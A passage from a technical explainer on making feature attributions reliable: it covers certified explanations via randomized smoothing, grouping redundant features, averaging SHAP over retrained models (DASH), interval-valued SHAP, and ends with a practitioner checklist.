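*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) gives up exact attributions to get a guarantee. The method adds Gaussian noise to 100 copies of the image and, in each copy, labels the highest-ranked $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "not important". It certifies a pixel's label if a statistical test shows that the pixel would get the same label in more than a fraction $\tau$ of all such copies, and abstains otherwise.

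The certified label then stays the same for any input change with a magnitude below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. A shift of size $R$ can lower the label's share of the noisy copies from $\tau$ to no less than one half, so the majority cannot change. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10.

That is a very small change for an image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by 0.00026, or about a fifteenth of one brightness level if the values run from 0 to 1.

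Anani and colleagues applied the certification method to 12 attribution techniques, using five ImageNet classifiers and 100 images. On ResNet-18, they could certify almost none of IG's pixel labels. The most certifiable input-level maps came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, followed by LRP, which passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules. A high certification rate did not always mean a good attribution. Plain gradients taken at the network's final layer were easy to certify because they formed nearly the same grid pattern for every image, and they located the right object no better than chance.

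IG's result is only weak evidence that its pixel ranking changes under perturbations within the certified radius of 0.10. The ranking is not stable under the random noise, but that noise typically has a magnitude of 0.15 × 388 ≈ 58, almost 600 times the radius. For the methods that do receive certificates, the guarantee covers the majority vote over noisy copies, not the map that the unmodified method would produce. Certification also requires 100 runs of the attribution method per image and discards the sign and size of each attribution.

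### Grouping redundant features

None of these methods determines how to divide credit between near-duplicate features. The data determine only their joint credit, so it makes sense to report that. One can compute the attributions as usual and add them up within each group of near-duplicates, or treat each group as a single player in the Shapley calculation.

Adding the Shapley values of the features in a group can give a different result from treating the group as one player. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, each feature gets 1/3, so the sum for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 2/3. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are treated as one player, that player and $x_3$ have equal roles, so each gets 1/2.

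When marginal SHAP treats the group as one player, it fills in all the group's missing values from the same data row, so it never combines one person's income with another's debts if both are in the group. In the earlier example of a model with an extra term for unrealistic inputs, the pair's attribution is almost exactly 1, with or without that term. Grouping also leaves far fewer teams to evaluate, since six groups form only 64.

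Grouping features hides which feature in a group the model relies on, which matters if one sensor might fail. It can also hide large opposing attributions, such as 10 and −9. Choosing the groups requires judgment, and dependence between groups can still make marginal and conditional SHAP disagree, as in the earlier mortgage example.

### Averaging over retrained models

Users who need separate numbers for correlated features can train the model several times and average the attributions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads propose a version of this called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). It trains $M$ models independently, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages those values over the models.

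Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two features' importance, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of their difference from one model to the next. After averaging over $M$ models, the standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt M$, so the chance of ranking the features in the wrong order is about $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Keeping this chance to 5% requires

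$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where 2.71 is the square of 1.645. A gap of half a standard deviation requires 11 models, and a gap of a tenth requires 271. The researchers suggest estimating both quantities from a pilot run of five models.

The paper's summary says that 25 or more models reduce the rate of reversals to below 1%, but by the paper's formula, this is true only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations. On simulated data, 25 models reduced reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. In the breast cancer data, the rate was still 29.8% for the hardest pair, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei. By the formula, this pair needs about 120 models. The paper reports no reversals with 50, but the test had only 50 models to draw from, so every ensemble of 50 was probably the same one.

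The simulation also shows why a remedy has to address the source of the instability. Recomputing SHAP on resampled data for a single trained model left the reversal rate at 16–19%, because this reduces sampling noise but not the variation caused by retraining. Another alternative, which left pairs of features unranked when their confidence intervals overlapped, had fewer reversals than DASH but ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

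For interchangeable features, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models can rank them, so DASH reports a tie. The averages will rarely be exactly equal, so the user needs a rule for declaring ties. The researchers divide the average difference by its standard error and treat the pair as tied if the ratio is between −1.96 and 1.96. With an average difference of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 25 models, the ratio is 1, which counts as a tie. The difference may still be real, in which case it would show up with more models.

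To save computation, the researchers suggest starting with five models and moving to 10 or 25 only for datasets with doubtful pairs. Based on a survey of 37 datasets, they estimate that this approach takes about 12 models on average.

Averaging attributions over models trained with different random seeds cannot add information that the data lack. Models trained on the same rows, like the trees in a random forest, can all rely more on the same near-duplicate feature because of chance patterns in those rows. Resampling the rows for each model reveals some of this uncertainty, but the average still gives more weight to features that happened to be more predictive in the original dataset.

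DASH also doesn't explain the deployed model itself. If a lender's model uses salary and ignores bonus, an average over 25 models may split the credit between the two features. That split would be a reasonable summary of what the data support, but it would misstate why the lender's model rejected a particular applicant. For debugging a deployed model, the researchers recommend reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

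A lender could avoid the mismatch by deploying the ensemble, but would then have to run every model for each applicant. SHAP is linear, so the SHAP values of an averaged prediction are the averages of the models' SHAP values, provided that all the models use the same background data and output scale. The explanation must average the signed values, because DASH's absolute values lose the direction of each feature's effect. If a feature's SHAP value is 1 in one model and −1 in another, its value for the averaged prediction is 0, but the average absolute value is 1.

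### Reporting ranges instead of points

Analysts can at least report the instability that remains. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces each SHAP value with a range. The range shows how far the value could move if a few more training cases with unknown outcomes were added and the tree's splits stayed fixed.

Suppose a leaf contains $N$ training cases, of which $n$ had the outcome, so the tree predicts $n/N$ there. If $m$ new cases join the leaf, the prediction could be anything from $n/(N+m)$ to $(n+m)/(N+m)$. If 3 of 5 cases had the outcome and two new cases join, the range is 0.43 to 0.71. With 300 of 500, it is 0.598 to 0.602. Each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so the software can find the lowest and highest values it could take by assigning the new cases, one at a time, to the leaf where each has the largest effect.

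For one patient whom a decision tree classified as non-diabetic, two added cases gave the following ranges for the size of each attribution:

| Feature | SHAP value, ignoring sign | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so the report should not rank one above the other. Both are clearly above age, so the report can still list them as the two main features. Checking for overlap is a cautious test, because the two features may reach the ends of their ranges under different assignments of the new cases. Zhu and colleagues describe a more precise test that computes the range of the difference directly, but they leave studying it in detail to future work.

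These ranges are much narrower than confidence intervals. In a leaf with 5 cases out of 10, two additions move the prediction by at most 0.083, while the prediction's ordinary standard error is 0.158. The ranges also don't account for different splits being chosen in retraining, which is the main problem with redundant features, or for errors in the patient's measurements.

A written disclosure can include these other causes. An invented example for a credit model reads: "Salary and bonus together were the main reason in 24 of 25 retrained models. Which of the two came first varied." This is less specific than a ranked list, but someone who retrains the model can check it. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that do something similar for input changes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads interpret the "known and foreseeable circumstances" that the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose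 as including instability.

Some questions can be answered by evaluating the model directly, without attributions. For the earlier model $x(4-x)$, two evaluations show that raising $x$ from 3 to 3.1 lowers the output from 3 to 2.79. The positive attribution does not show this decrease. When features are correlated, the person asking must also specify how the other features change. Raising salary while leaving total income unchanged describes an applicant who may not exist. The answer holds only for the current model.

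### A procedure for practitioners

1. **Write down the question.** If it asks what would happen after a particular change, evaluate the model with that change. Completeness prevents SHAP and IG attributions from answering such questions reliably.
2. **Choose the baseline or value function before looking at any results.** Marginal and conditional SHAP can disagree when features are correlated. Record the choice, together with the output scale (probability or log-odds).
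3. **Rerun the explanation on the unchanged input.** Draw a new background sample for SHAP, and double the number of steps for IG. Increase the sample or the steps until the remaining changes are smaller than the differences that the report will mention. This deals with numerical error.
4. **Group features that carry nearly the same information.** The data may determine their joint credit but not its division.
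5. **Alter the input by realistic measurement errors.** Keep only the copies whose output barely changes, and reuse the same random draws. Large movements that remain point to kinks, tree thresholds or curvature. A smoother model may help if retraining is possible.
6. **Retrain at least five times, with new seeds and resampled rows.** If two features change places, the training data do not settle their order. Report a tie, or use the sample-size formula to decide whether more models are worth the cost.
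7. **Report only the statements that survived these checks.** Often that will be a set of leading features without an order. If the explanation is for a person affected by a decision, make sure that it describes the model that made the decision.
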